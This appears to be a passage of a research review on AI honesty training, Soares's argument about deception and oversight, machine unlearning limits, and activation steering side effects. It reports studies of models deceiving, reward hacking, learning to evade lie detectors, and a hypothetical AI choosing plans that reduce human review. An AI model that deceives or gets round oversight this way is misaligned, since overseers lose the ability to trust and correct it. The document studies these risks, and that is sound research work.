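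### How far honesty and dishonesty spread

The best evidence that training can produce a general aversion comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented a standard mix of reinforcement learning with a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, humility and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of reinforcement learning without this addition on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

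Training the traits only in conversations about health also reduced deception and reward hacking in other subjects. Prompts to play a harmful character had less effect after the training, while prompts for helpful health advice still worked as well. These results count against a simple version of Soares's third premise, in which an aversion covers only the kinds of situation that occur in training. But his worry is about situations that the AI doesn't recognize as related to deception, and better scores on honesty tests don't rule out deception in those situations.

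Dishonesty can spread too, as part of emergent misalignment. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found that models fine-tuned on bad examples from a narrow subject also lied more in high-stakes situations. In one experiment, making 1% of the training samples bad was enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that such samples raised dishonesty and deception in every model tested. Models seem to have a general representation of dishonest conduct, through which training can make them more or less honest. They may therefore be able to learn a broad aversion to deception, but that aversion may also be easy to erode.

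Not every falsehood has this effect. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen2.5 32B infer bloggers' gender from their posts, and it was wrong in 29% of 400 cases. They fine-tuned some copies of the model on its wrong answers and others on its right ones. Both kinds of training had nearly the same effects on the copies' answers to questions about other subjects.

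In a stricter version, Africa and Pfau used 34 persuasive but wrong answers. A probe could recover the blogger's true gender from the model's activations in 74% of these cases, so the model often had the information it was contradicting. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more dishonest about Chinese state censorship, but didn't make it lie more under pressure on another test. They suggest that dishonesty may spread when the model treats the behavior as deceptive. But explicitly telling the model to play a deceiver had no consistent effect, so this explanation is far from certain.

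Research on lie detectors also raises doubts about whether deception is a single category. Anthropic notes that earlier detectors failed to generalize from one type of lie to another, although this may be because researchers trained them on lies the models wouldn't have told on their own. Cooney, Africa and Irving add in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Experiments on those models may reveal little about real deception.

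Even when honesty training helps, the gain can be small. In the study of conflicting incentives, it lowered the deception rate from 21% to 17–18%, while training that favored the business raised it to 23–25%. Another kind of training made the model's lies more successful in some conversations without clearly changing how often it lied, which is further evidence that a model's skill at deceiving and its tendency to deceive can change separately.

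### What a general check would cost

Soares's fourth premise concerns how much removing deception would damage useful skills. If the aversion in his story also reacted to graphs, it might make the AI worse at strategy games or route planning. But an AI has to turn its abstract solution back into actions before it can mislead anyone. Developers could let it reason in any form and train it to check the resulting plan, in this case by considering whether the new schedule would reduce human review. This would be a form of context gating, since the AI would still restate problems and would reject only some of the resulting plans.

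One reader gave the human example of business owners who refuse to break certain rules. Someone suggests that the owners describe their work as a search for a path through a graph and hire contractors to carry out whatever the search returns. A colleague objects that this is just a way around the rules, and that the owners should first make sure the contractors won't have to break them. The owners can still use graphs for everything else.

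A check like this requires understanding what people know and would want to know. The AI in the story lacks this understanding because its training suppressed all thought of human review. Jose makes the related point that an AI of this kind can notice that it misleads people, and would have a reason to look if its goals included not deceiving them. The story is therefore partly a warning against removing an AI's understanding of deception along with its disposition to deceive.

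A reader who defended Soares replied that a fixed check would eventually fail as the AI developed new ways of thinking. To keep up, the AI would have to apply its full intelligence to the check, and getting it to do that might be as hard as giving it the right goals. If so, the main obstacle is the difficulty of instilling a goal, not the loss of general reasoning. Penalties don't reliably instill one. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), training against a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

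### From weak models to strong ones

Soares expects training against deception to look successful in weak AI, so its success there doesn't reassure him. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he adds that first scientific theories have often failed under this kind of stress, and that a failure with a powerful AI would leave no chance to retrain it.

So far, greater capability doesn't seem to make models either reliably honest or steadily more deceptive. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models were more accurate but not more honest under pressure. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that with detector-assisted training, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. However, the method was brittle when the data changed.

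These trends can't refute Soares, because he predicts a sudden failure when existing habits combine in a new way, and almost any good result in current models is compatible with that prediction. This makes his argument hard to test by waiting, but researchers could test the mechanism directly. They could train models of several sizes to be honest in ordinary conversation, then give them abstract scheduling problems where the highest-scoring answer also reduces human oversight, with enough information in the prompts to work this out. If larger models chose that answer more often than smaller ones, despite scoring equally well on honesty, the result would support Soares. The researchers could then train the models to check their plans for effects on oversight and see whether they still solved ordinary scheduling problems as well as before.

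## Unlearning: what is lost when knowledge is removed

Removing knowledge or abilities from a model through unlearning may also damage useful skills that share machinery with them. Several researchers have worked out the smallest possible loss mathematically, and others have measured the damage unlearning methods do in practice. Much of the measured damage comes from the methods rather than from any mathematical limit, and it mainly affects knowledge close to the target.

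### Projecting out a direction

Suppose that an unwanted behavior goes with a direction u in a model's activations and a wanted one with a direction v, both of length 1, and that the cosine between them is c. Projecting out u also subtracts the part of v that lies along u, which leaves

v′ = v − c · u,

with a length of √(1 − c²). At c = 0.7, about the cosine that Glazer and colleagues measured between creativity and hallucination, v loses 49% of its squared length. At c = 0.1 it loses only 1%.

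This doesn't mean that the model loses 49% or 1% of the wanted behavior. Later layers respond only to some directions in the activations. If a later layer reads them along a direction r, the signal it receives from v changes from r · v to

r · v − c (r · u).

The signal is unchanged if r is at right angles to u, even at c = 0.7, and disappears if r is the same as u, even at c = 0.1. The effect on behavior therefore depends on which part of v the rest of the network uses, and the cosine doesn't measure that.

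The useful skill may also work with a weaker signal. At c = 0.7, the remaining vector has 71% of its original length. If a later layer depends only on whether a value is positive or negative, the shrinkage matters only when the value was already close to zero. The projection also doesn't guarantee that the unwanted behavior is gone, because a network can encode a property in a curved pattern that no single direction captures. A more general limit has to be stated in terms of information instead of directions.

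### The least information that erasure must remove

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives such a limit. Let A be the concept to erase, such as gender, let X be the model's representation of a text, and let Z be the output of a function that takes X and tries to erase A. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. Mutual information, I(Z; A), is the number of bits that Z reveals about A. If the erasure is perfect, so that I(Z; A) = 0, then

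I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows A. At best, then, erasure removes the information about A and nothing else.

Identifying one of eight equally common words (king, queen, actor, actress, uncle, aunt, waiter and waitress) takes 3 bits, or 2 bits if the gender is already known. Replacing both words in each pair with a neutral one, such as "monarch" for king and queen, loses the bit for gender and keeps the other two, which is the most that can be kept when gender is fully removed.

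Erasing one concept while preserving another is harder when the two are entangled. Suppose a hospital employs equal numbers of men and women. Three-quarters of the men are surgeons and the rest are nurses, while the women have the opposite split. Once an employee's gender is known, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain about their profession. An eraser that removes gender can keep at most that much information. It can reach this limit by recording only whether each employee has the more common job for their gender. The answer is yes for three-quarters of both men and women, so it can't be used to infer gender. But it can't be used to infer profession either, because a yes is equally likely to mean a male surgeon or a female nurse. The limit measures the amount of information kept, regardless of whether anyone can use it. A different eraser could preserve some information about profession by keeping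 fewer bits in total, but no eraser could preserve all of it, because profession predicts gender.

If a developer can tolerate some leakage, the limit on how much an eraser can retain is higher. An eraser that retains u bits reveals at least u − H(X | A) bits about the concept, so keeping 2.5 of the 3 bits in the eight-word example would reveal at least half a bit about gender.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that no representation occurs in both groups (men and women), and that the eraser's only input is the representation. The first assumption is an approximation, because activations vary continuously.

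Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe a way to approach the limit in practice. They train one network to turn X into Z, and another to reconstruct X from Z and the concept together. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ · (dependence between Z and the concept),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The second network receives the concept separately, so Z doesn't have to contain it, but Z does have to contain everything else. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of the concept, Z provably retains as much information as any erased representation could.

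This result assumes that X consists of the concept and an independent remainder. If the two are not independent, as in the hospital, part of the remainder reveals the concept, and no method can both keep that part and erase the concept. In the researchers' simulations, small departures from independence caused correspondingly small losses.

They also tested the method on short biographies, trying to erase gender while preserving profession. After erasure, a classifier using representations from BERT, an older Google language model, could identify gender with about 56% accuracy, which is roughly chance. It could still identify a person's profession, out of 28, with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method preserved only about 61% accuracy on profession, even though it had used the profession labels in training, so at least 13 points of its loss were avoidable.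 In general, a loss measured with one method is only an upper limit on the loss that entanglement makes unavoidable.

### A trade-off in image models

A developer may want an image model to stop drawing horses and continue to draw donkeys. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a limit for this kind of removal:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L.

- γ is the retention error: the average distance by which the edit moves the model's activations for prompts about other concepts.
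- κ is the entanglement: the share of the target's region in activation space that overlaps with the regions of other concepts, from 0 to 1.
- ε is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- L is the model's sensitivity: moving the activations by a distance x changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most L · x.

The argument starts with activations at which the original model reliably draws a horse. To lower the probability of drawing a horse to ε, an edit must move these activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to donkeys and other concepts, so the edit moves their activations too. If κ is above zero, no edit can remove the target completely and leave everything else unchanged.

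The proof assumes that a finite L exists and that successful removal moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. It also assumes some regularity in how often other prompts land in the overlap, because the overlap could take up most of the horse region and still contain very few donkey prompts. γ measures movement, which doesn't necessarily make the pictures worse, just as shortening a vector doesn't necessarily remove a behavior.

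Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets. The table shows averages for four of the methods. Indirect prompts suggest the target without naming it, for example by mentioning a jockey at a racetrack.

| Method | Target removed when named | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Related concepts preserved |
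|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods removed more than 90% of the targets while preserving more than 80% of the related concepts. That fits the theory, but the methods differ in ways the theory doesn't explain. SLD left fewer traces of the target than STEREO and preserved related concepts about three times as well, so STEREO must have done a lot of unnecessary damage.

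The effect of entanglement is clearest within a single method. When STEREO removed castles (κ = 0.27), activations for related concepts moved by 75.9 units on average, and preservation of those concepts was 32%. When it removed dogs (κ = 0.89), activations moved by 257.0 units, almost exactly in proportion to κ, and preservation was 2%. In a test with five other targets and four methods, however, average preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% between the least and most entangled targets. The choice of method seems to matter at least as much as entanglement.

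### Why context gating may avoid these limits

Context gating leaves the mechanism in place, so it doesn't attempt the removal these limits describe. In the image result, ε covers every possible prompt, so a developer who wants horses only in children's stories isn't trying to make ε small. A filter on the finished pictures could even block every horse without changing the model's internal activations, which would break the assumption about L.

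The information limit applies to a single erased representation that must serve every purpose. A gate can keep the full representation and control how the model uses it based on extra information, such as whether the user asked for fiction. In the hospital example, a system could use the full records for payroll and hide gender and profession during a blind review of job performance.

A gate leaves the knowledge in the model, so it gives little protection against someone who can evade it or who has the weights and can remove it. This makes gating less suitable for dangerous knowledge than for flattery or fabrication.

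### The standard of a model that never saw the data

In *Position* (2026), Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for too many different goals. They would reserve it for making a model practically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data minus the part to be forgotten.

An awkward consequence of this standard is that the unlearned model must lose any skill that the original model learned only because of F. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's AI, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Teaching the model to refuse those problems wouldn't count as unlearning, because it would still be better at mathematics. Conversely, if a fact in F also appears elsewhere in D, the unlearned model should still know it.

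Losing a useful skill can be a sign that unlearning worked. For example, a model that had unlearned every flattering conversation in its training data would also lose whatever those conversations had taught it about tact. A developer who wants to remove a fault but keep a skill that came from the same data is attempting what Yoon and colleagues would call suppression, editing or alignment, rather than unlearning.

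One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a large model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model, as long as they say so. Another objection is that a retrained model may make up answers about the missing facts. Yoon and colleagues accept this because their definition guarantees only that the data's influence is gone. Unlearning could therefore replace knowledge with made-up answers unless the developer also teaches the model to decline to answer.

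### Damage to shared facts

Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the data shows how much of the loss comes from the missing data and how much from the unlearning method. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK for this purpose. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a list of highlights. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. After fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on all five documents, the researchers tried to make the model forget one of them. Ideally, it would forget the 12 professors who appear only in that document and remember the 60 who also appear in the others.

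The researchers tested nine versions of unlearning. Gradient ascent, the simplest, trains the model to be worse at predicting the unwanted document. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the document as the rejected answer in preference training. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the document toward random directions and is meant to leave its activations on other text unchanged. TAU combines gradient ascent with subtracting the weight changes that training on the document would cause. The table shows how closely each model's answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100, and the model's average score on six general benchmarks.

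| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

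The retrained model forgot the document and still knew practically all of the shared facts, so a model can do both. But across all nine unlearning methods, the score for shared facts fell to between 33.5 and 74.0, and the models still remembered much of what they should have forgotten.

Part of the damage reflects how the researchers ran the test. They stopped each method after the first pass through the data in which the score for facts found only in the other documents fell below 70, so every method had to lower that score somewhat. But this rule doesn't explain why scores for shared facts usually fell even more. The general benchmarks would have shown little of this damage, since they fell by less than five points even in the worst case. As with deleting the weights behind harmful text, the damage was greatest to what was closely related to the target.

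### Training models with different amounts of entanglement

DUSK shows that unlearning damages related knowledge, but it doesn't show that entanglement inside the model causes the damage. Earlier studies had tested this by changing the data or the unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) changed the model instead. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on the same English Wikipedia articles and varied how entangled biology was with everything else.

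Selective gradient masking sets aside a small part of the network for one subject. In this experiment, the subject was biology, and the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved part changed. For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved part was switched off so that the model learned to work without it. The model trained normally on the rest.

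The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. The researchers averaged each model's final-layer activations over each article in a sample, then compared the results for biology with those for other subjects. On all three measures they used, more masking increased the separation between subjects. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models with 40% masking or less form a more entangled group than those with 60% or more.

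Wybitul and colleagues then tried to remove biology with three methods, without giving the methods any information about how the models had been trained. One was RMU. Another, weighted gradient ascent, minimizes

(loss on other subjects) − λ · (weighted loss on biology),

where the weighting concentrates on words that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization continues training on the other subjects while rewarding the model for moving its weights away from their original values.

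The researchers compared the models at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes perplexity about 1.5 times as high. With weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, the most entangled model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most disentangled models did. With weight divergence regularization, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the models' error ranges overlapped.

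This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement inside a model makes unlearning more damaging, because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. However, masking also concentrates biology in a few parts of the network, which could itself make it easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. They also trained only one model at each level, and with RMU, the model with 20% masking broke the trend by doing about as well as the disentangled models.

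The choice of unlearning method again made a larger difference than disentangling the model. RMU's losses on other subjects were about a hundredth of those from weight divergence regularization, whereas disentangling reduced losses at most fourfold. Damage was worse in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which are close to biology and which none of the methods tried to protect. Disentangled models also did better in these subjects with two of the methods, but RMU's results were less clear.

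### Preparing for removal during training

Selective gradient masking is also a removal method. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced it as a way to train a model normally on most subjects and then delete the part of the model reserved for a dangerous one. The usual alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, but filters miss some of it. For example, an article about a disease may be labeled "medicine" but contain a good deal of biology.

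Masking can handle some of these labeling mistakes. Once the reserved part has started to specialize in biology, unlabeled biology text tends to change that part more than the rest of the network. One test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text was left unlabeled (144 million tokens), the model retained as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. Leakage into the rest of the network also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

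They then compared masking with two filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only articles labeled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For any given performance on other subjects, masking left the model with less biology. To show the cost, the researchers estimated how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. On biology itself, the reduction was 99% for masking and 95% or 96% for the filters. On other subjects, where smaller reductions are better, the results were:

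| Method | Subjects close to biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% to 6% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than an ordinary one on general subjects, because they were trained on extra general text in place of the biology. Masking made general training slightly less efficient, and the loss of efficiency was much larger for subjects close to biology. It's hard to say how much of that 38% is a mistake. An explanation of how an enzyme works belongs to both medicine and biology, and whether the model should forget it depends on why the developer wanted to remove biology.

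Trusted users could have the complete version, as with Anthropic's removable modules. However, full masking makes the reserved part learn slowly. Even before the deletion, the model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model would learn with 85% less computing. Relaxing the masking reduced this problem and still allowed strong removal. These experiments used small models and measured prediction, so they don't show whether the method would remove a much larger model's ability to help with a weapon.

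### Dual-use science

With dangerous science, even deciding what to remove can be hard. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may be able to work out a dangerous procedure from individually harmless facts. A model that has forgotten one way of making a toxic chemical might work out another from ordinary chemistry. Removing that chemistry too would prevent this, but it would make the model less useful to chemists.

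Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. A model that no longer understands a type of security flaw may miss it in a user's program or write code that contains it. Barez and colleagues therefore expect unlearning to work better for deleting specific personal data than for controlling broad capabilities. They argue that such failures could happen but do not measure how often they do.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to protect the useful side of cybersecurity directly. The method runs a model on legitimate security questions and finds the main directions in its activations, which form the columns of a matrix V. It then passes every change ΔW to the model's weights through a projection:

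ΔW (I − VVᵀ).

If an activation h lies entirely within the protected directions, (I − VVᵀ)h is zero, so the change has no effect. In the layers Ronchetti edited, protecting 95% of the variation in these activations took only 8% of the dimensions on average, which left the other 92% open to changes.

Four models were then trained, using only the unprotected directions, to get worse at predicting text about cyberattacks. The table shows their results before and after this training. Both sets of questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

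| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Accuracy on hazardous knowledge | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

In Qwen, the method made the model much less likely to answer hazardous requests but hardly changed its knowledge. SmolLM3 almost never refused anything before, and the method didn't change that. Ronchetti argues that making hazardous text less likely leads a model to fall back on refusals if it has already learned to refuse.

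Only Granite lost much of its hazardous knowledge, and it lost much of its general knowledge too. Above the level expected from guessing, its score fell by about 77% on hazardous questions and 73% on general ones, so the removal was barely selective. The projection guarantees only that activations in the protected directions pass through the edited weights unchanged. Questions about history or law can produce activations outside those directions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

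All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the legitimate security questions, but this figure counts every response that isn't a refusal, including wrong answers. A model that had lost most of its security knowledge could score just as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models can still answer these questions correctly, which is the skill closest to the hazard.

Further training can often restore knowledge that seemed to have been removed. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the typical failure when unlearning is done for safety.

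### Knowledge and toxic language

An unlearning method that works for facts may be wrong for toxic language. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) draws this kind of distinction, though it covers only two types of unlearning goal and four small models.

Gradient ascent on text containing a dangerous fact makes a model worse at predicting that text, which is at least a step toward removing the fact. Gradient ascent on abusive posts, however, could make the model worse at recognizing abuse as well as writing it.

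When Li, Davies and Nadeau cut 12 connections in GPT-2, the model wrote less abuse but could predict abusive text almost as well as before. This may be close to what a developer wants for toxic language, as long as the model can still use its knowledge of such text to recognize abuse. It would count as a failure if the goal were to remove a dangerous fact.

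## Steering: side effects of changing a model's activations

Unlike unlearning, steering doesn't change a model's weights. It can still damage useful skills, because later layers use the altered activations for everything the model does. The damage depends on how strong the steering is, when it is active, and how the developer made the steering vector.

### Making and applying a steering vector

Developers usually make a steering vector from contrasting examples. For sycophancy, they might collect questions in which a user states an opinion, and pair each question with one answer that agrees and one that doesn't. They run the model on both versions and record the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at the answer in a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference over N pairs:

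v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

Whatever the two versions have in common, such as the subject of the question, cancels out. The developer then adds αv to the residual stream in that layer, using a negative α to make the model less sycophantic. Glazer and colleagues used the same method with creativity. The best layer varies between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared every layer of four models and found that steering worked best about a third to halfway through three of them, and about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. The same α can also change activations slightly in one layer and drastically in another, because activations differ in size. Raj therefore reports strength as the length of αv divided by the typical length of h.

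Projection instead subtracts only the component of each activation that lies along the vector. Suppose this component is 6 in a flattering reply and 0 in a solution to a math problem. Subtracting 6 from both brings the reply to 0 but pushes the solution to −6, a value the model might never produce by itself. Projection brings the reply to 0 and leaves the solution unchanged. However, if ordinary text has a component of 2, projection removes that too, so some methods set the component to its average in examples without the behavior.

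### How gains and losses grow with strength

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved two theorems about adding a vector of length r. The first concerns the target behavior. Let B be the probability of a good response minus the probability of a bad one, and let B₀ be its value without steering. Then

B(r) ≥ tanh(c · r + arctanh B₀),

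where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 and c is a positive constant. The theorem requires steering to change the last layer in proportion to r, and to raise the score of every good answer relative to every bad one by at least a fixed margin. If both conditions hold, a long enough vector makes good behavior almost certain.

The second theorem limits the probability P of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behavior:

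P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · k · (1 + q · r²)).

P₀ is the probability without steering, q is a positive constant, and k is a constant below 1 that makes the limit somewhat loose. The theorem assumes that steering pushes the scores of the T most likely answers up or down at random, and it holds with probability 1 − 2/T (80% for ten answers). For small vectors, the pushes that favor the right answer largely cancel those that favor a wrong one, and the remaining loss grows with the square of the vector's length.

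The gain in the target behavior is at first roughly linear in the vector's length. If a vector improves the target behavior by 20 percentage points and lowers general accuracy by 4, halving its length would improve the behavior by about 10 points and lower accuracy by only 1. Doubling the original length would lower accuracy by about 16 points and improve the behavior by at most about 40.

Halving the vector's length works less well against an entrenched fault, because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at its ends. With c = 1 and B₀ = −0.99, a vector of length 1 raises the guaranteed score by about 0.06. A vector of length 0.5 raises it by about 0.017, only 27% as much.

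Wolf and colleagues tested the theorems mainly on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model. They steered the base version away from harmful and racist responses and the chat version toward them. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the behavior score in every case, while accuracy on questions about law, genetics and computer science fell only moderately. Programming scores also peaked near zero strength. The shapes of the curves fitted the theory better than the numbers did. Fitting the first curve to the data required a c between 0.5 and 3, but measuring c directly from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4.

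The second theorem covers only unrelated questions, which excludes the skills most likely to share machinery with the fault. If a vector consistently pushes some skill toward wrong answers, the pushes don't cancel, and part of the loss in that skill is proportional to the vector's length. Halving the length then halves that part of the loss, along with the benefit.

This suggests testing a vector by steering slightly in both directions. If a skill gets worse both ways, the cause is probably general disruption, while a skill that improves in one direction and declines in the other has a systematic link to the vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports the second pattern in Gemma 2. Weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't meant to affect, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. Factual accuracy also showed this pattern in the earlier creativity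 experiment.

### What steering can change

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors. The table compares steering with telling the same model to adopt the behavior. Another model scored how strongly each behavior appeared, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
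| Misaligned behavior, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering seems better suited to changing a model's dispositions than to supplying knowledge. That is encouraging for efforts to remove faults such as flattery, but Bas and Novak strengthened these faults and didn't test whether steering could weaken them.

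The steered answers were also of much lower quality. As the steering strength increased, the target behavior became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Average relevance was 44 with steering and 79 to 82 with prompting. But Bas and Novak used a single layer and strengths of up to 20, so the steering average probably includes many settings that no developer would choose.

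Raj looked for settings that a developer could use. For seven behaviors in four models, he chose the steering strength that had the largest effect without lowering accuracy on three tests of general knowledge, science and common sense by more than a set limit. He then checked each setting on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction allowed no steering, and only 9 of the other 24 passed the check. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. The strictest limit was hard to meet partly because Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was small.

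The chosen settings raised or lowered the probability of the targeted answer by about 12 points on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect.

Performance fell more on skills outside the three tests. At the settings chosen to meet the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 10 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%.

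The effects on multiple-choice answers also didn't always carry over to written ones. Steering away from sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score in written answers from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. But steering away from hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, and so did steering toward hallucination. By the two-direction test above, this looks more like general disruption than control of fabrication.

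### Side effects on other safety-related behavior

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of side effects for five methods in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Two of the methods find a direction from average differences and project it out, one of them with the adjustment for a neutral level. The other three add a vector computed from average differences or from the main direction in which the examples vary.

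The researchers steered the models to hallucinate less, to show less bias or to stop refusing harmful requests. They then tested every model on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behavior. If y is the score on a dataset before steering, y′ the score after it and n the number of datasets outside the target area, their measure of side effects is

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ).

Squaring the changes makes improvements count as much as losses, and a few large changes can dominate the result. A 30-point change on one of nine datasets, with no change on the other eight, gives an entanglement of 10 points.

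Side effects were largest for social behaviors (such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation) and normative judgment (moral and political questions). In both areas they exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other models. At worst, a social behavior worsened by 76%, and removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Reasoning was stable, with entanglement below 2% in every case. A developer who ran only reasoning tests would have missed most of the side effects.

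Two methods of steering against hallucination improved Llama's score on unsupported factual claims by roughly half, but no method worked well for such claims in Gemma or Qwen. When steering succeeded, its side effects were generally mild, except that steering models to stick to the text in the prompt also shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The benchmark didn't test the skills closest to fabrication, such as creative writing and inference beyond known facts, so these results don't show whether steering affects them.

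### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering is a form of context gating. The developer computes a condition vector c from examples of prompts that call for steering, and adds the steering vector only if

cos(h, c) > τ,

where h is the model's activation on the current prompt and τ is a threshold. On prompts that don't meet the condition, the model runs as usual.

The gate helped in two of the three areas that Siu and colleagues steered. When they removed refusals, gated steering was as effective as unrestricted steering, with side effects close to those of a much more cautious setting. It was also usually the most effective option against hallucination. It did worse against bias, because the test questions resembled ordinary instructions and the gate opened too often. Steering Llama to stick to the prompt made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even with a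 gate.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) directly measured the side effects of steering on ordinary prompts. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered when it should have refused. They had another model write 19 harmful variations of each request and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. The table shows averages over the four models after steering toward refusal. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer vary the strength of the steering from prompt to prompt.

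| Steering | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | 63.8% |
| Always on | 90.3% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| Gated | 72.5% | 80.4% | 62.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | 57.8% |

Gating almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge, but the models still refused many harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the knowledge score fell by only 0.07 points, while the share of these harmless prompts it answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. Few exam questions resemble requests for a weapon, so the gate rarely opens during an exam. As with unlearning, most of the damage affected harmless material similar to what the method targeted.

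Developers can also make the gate more selective. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) separates the decision of when to steer from the choice of vector and adjusts the steering strength for each input. *GAPS* (2026) describes a gate for each neuron that changes the neuron's activation only if it is more typical of the unwanted behavior than of the wanted one.

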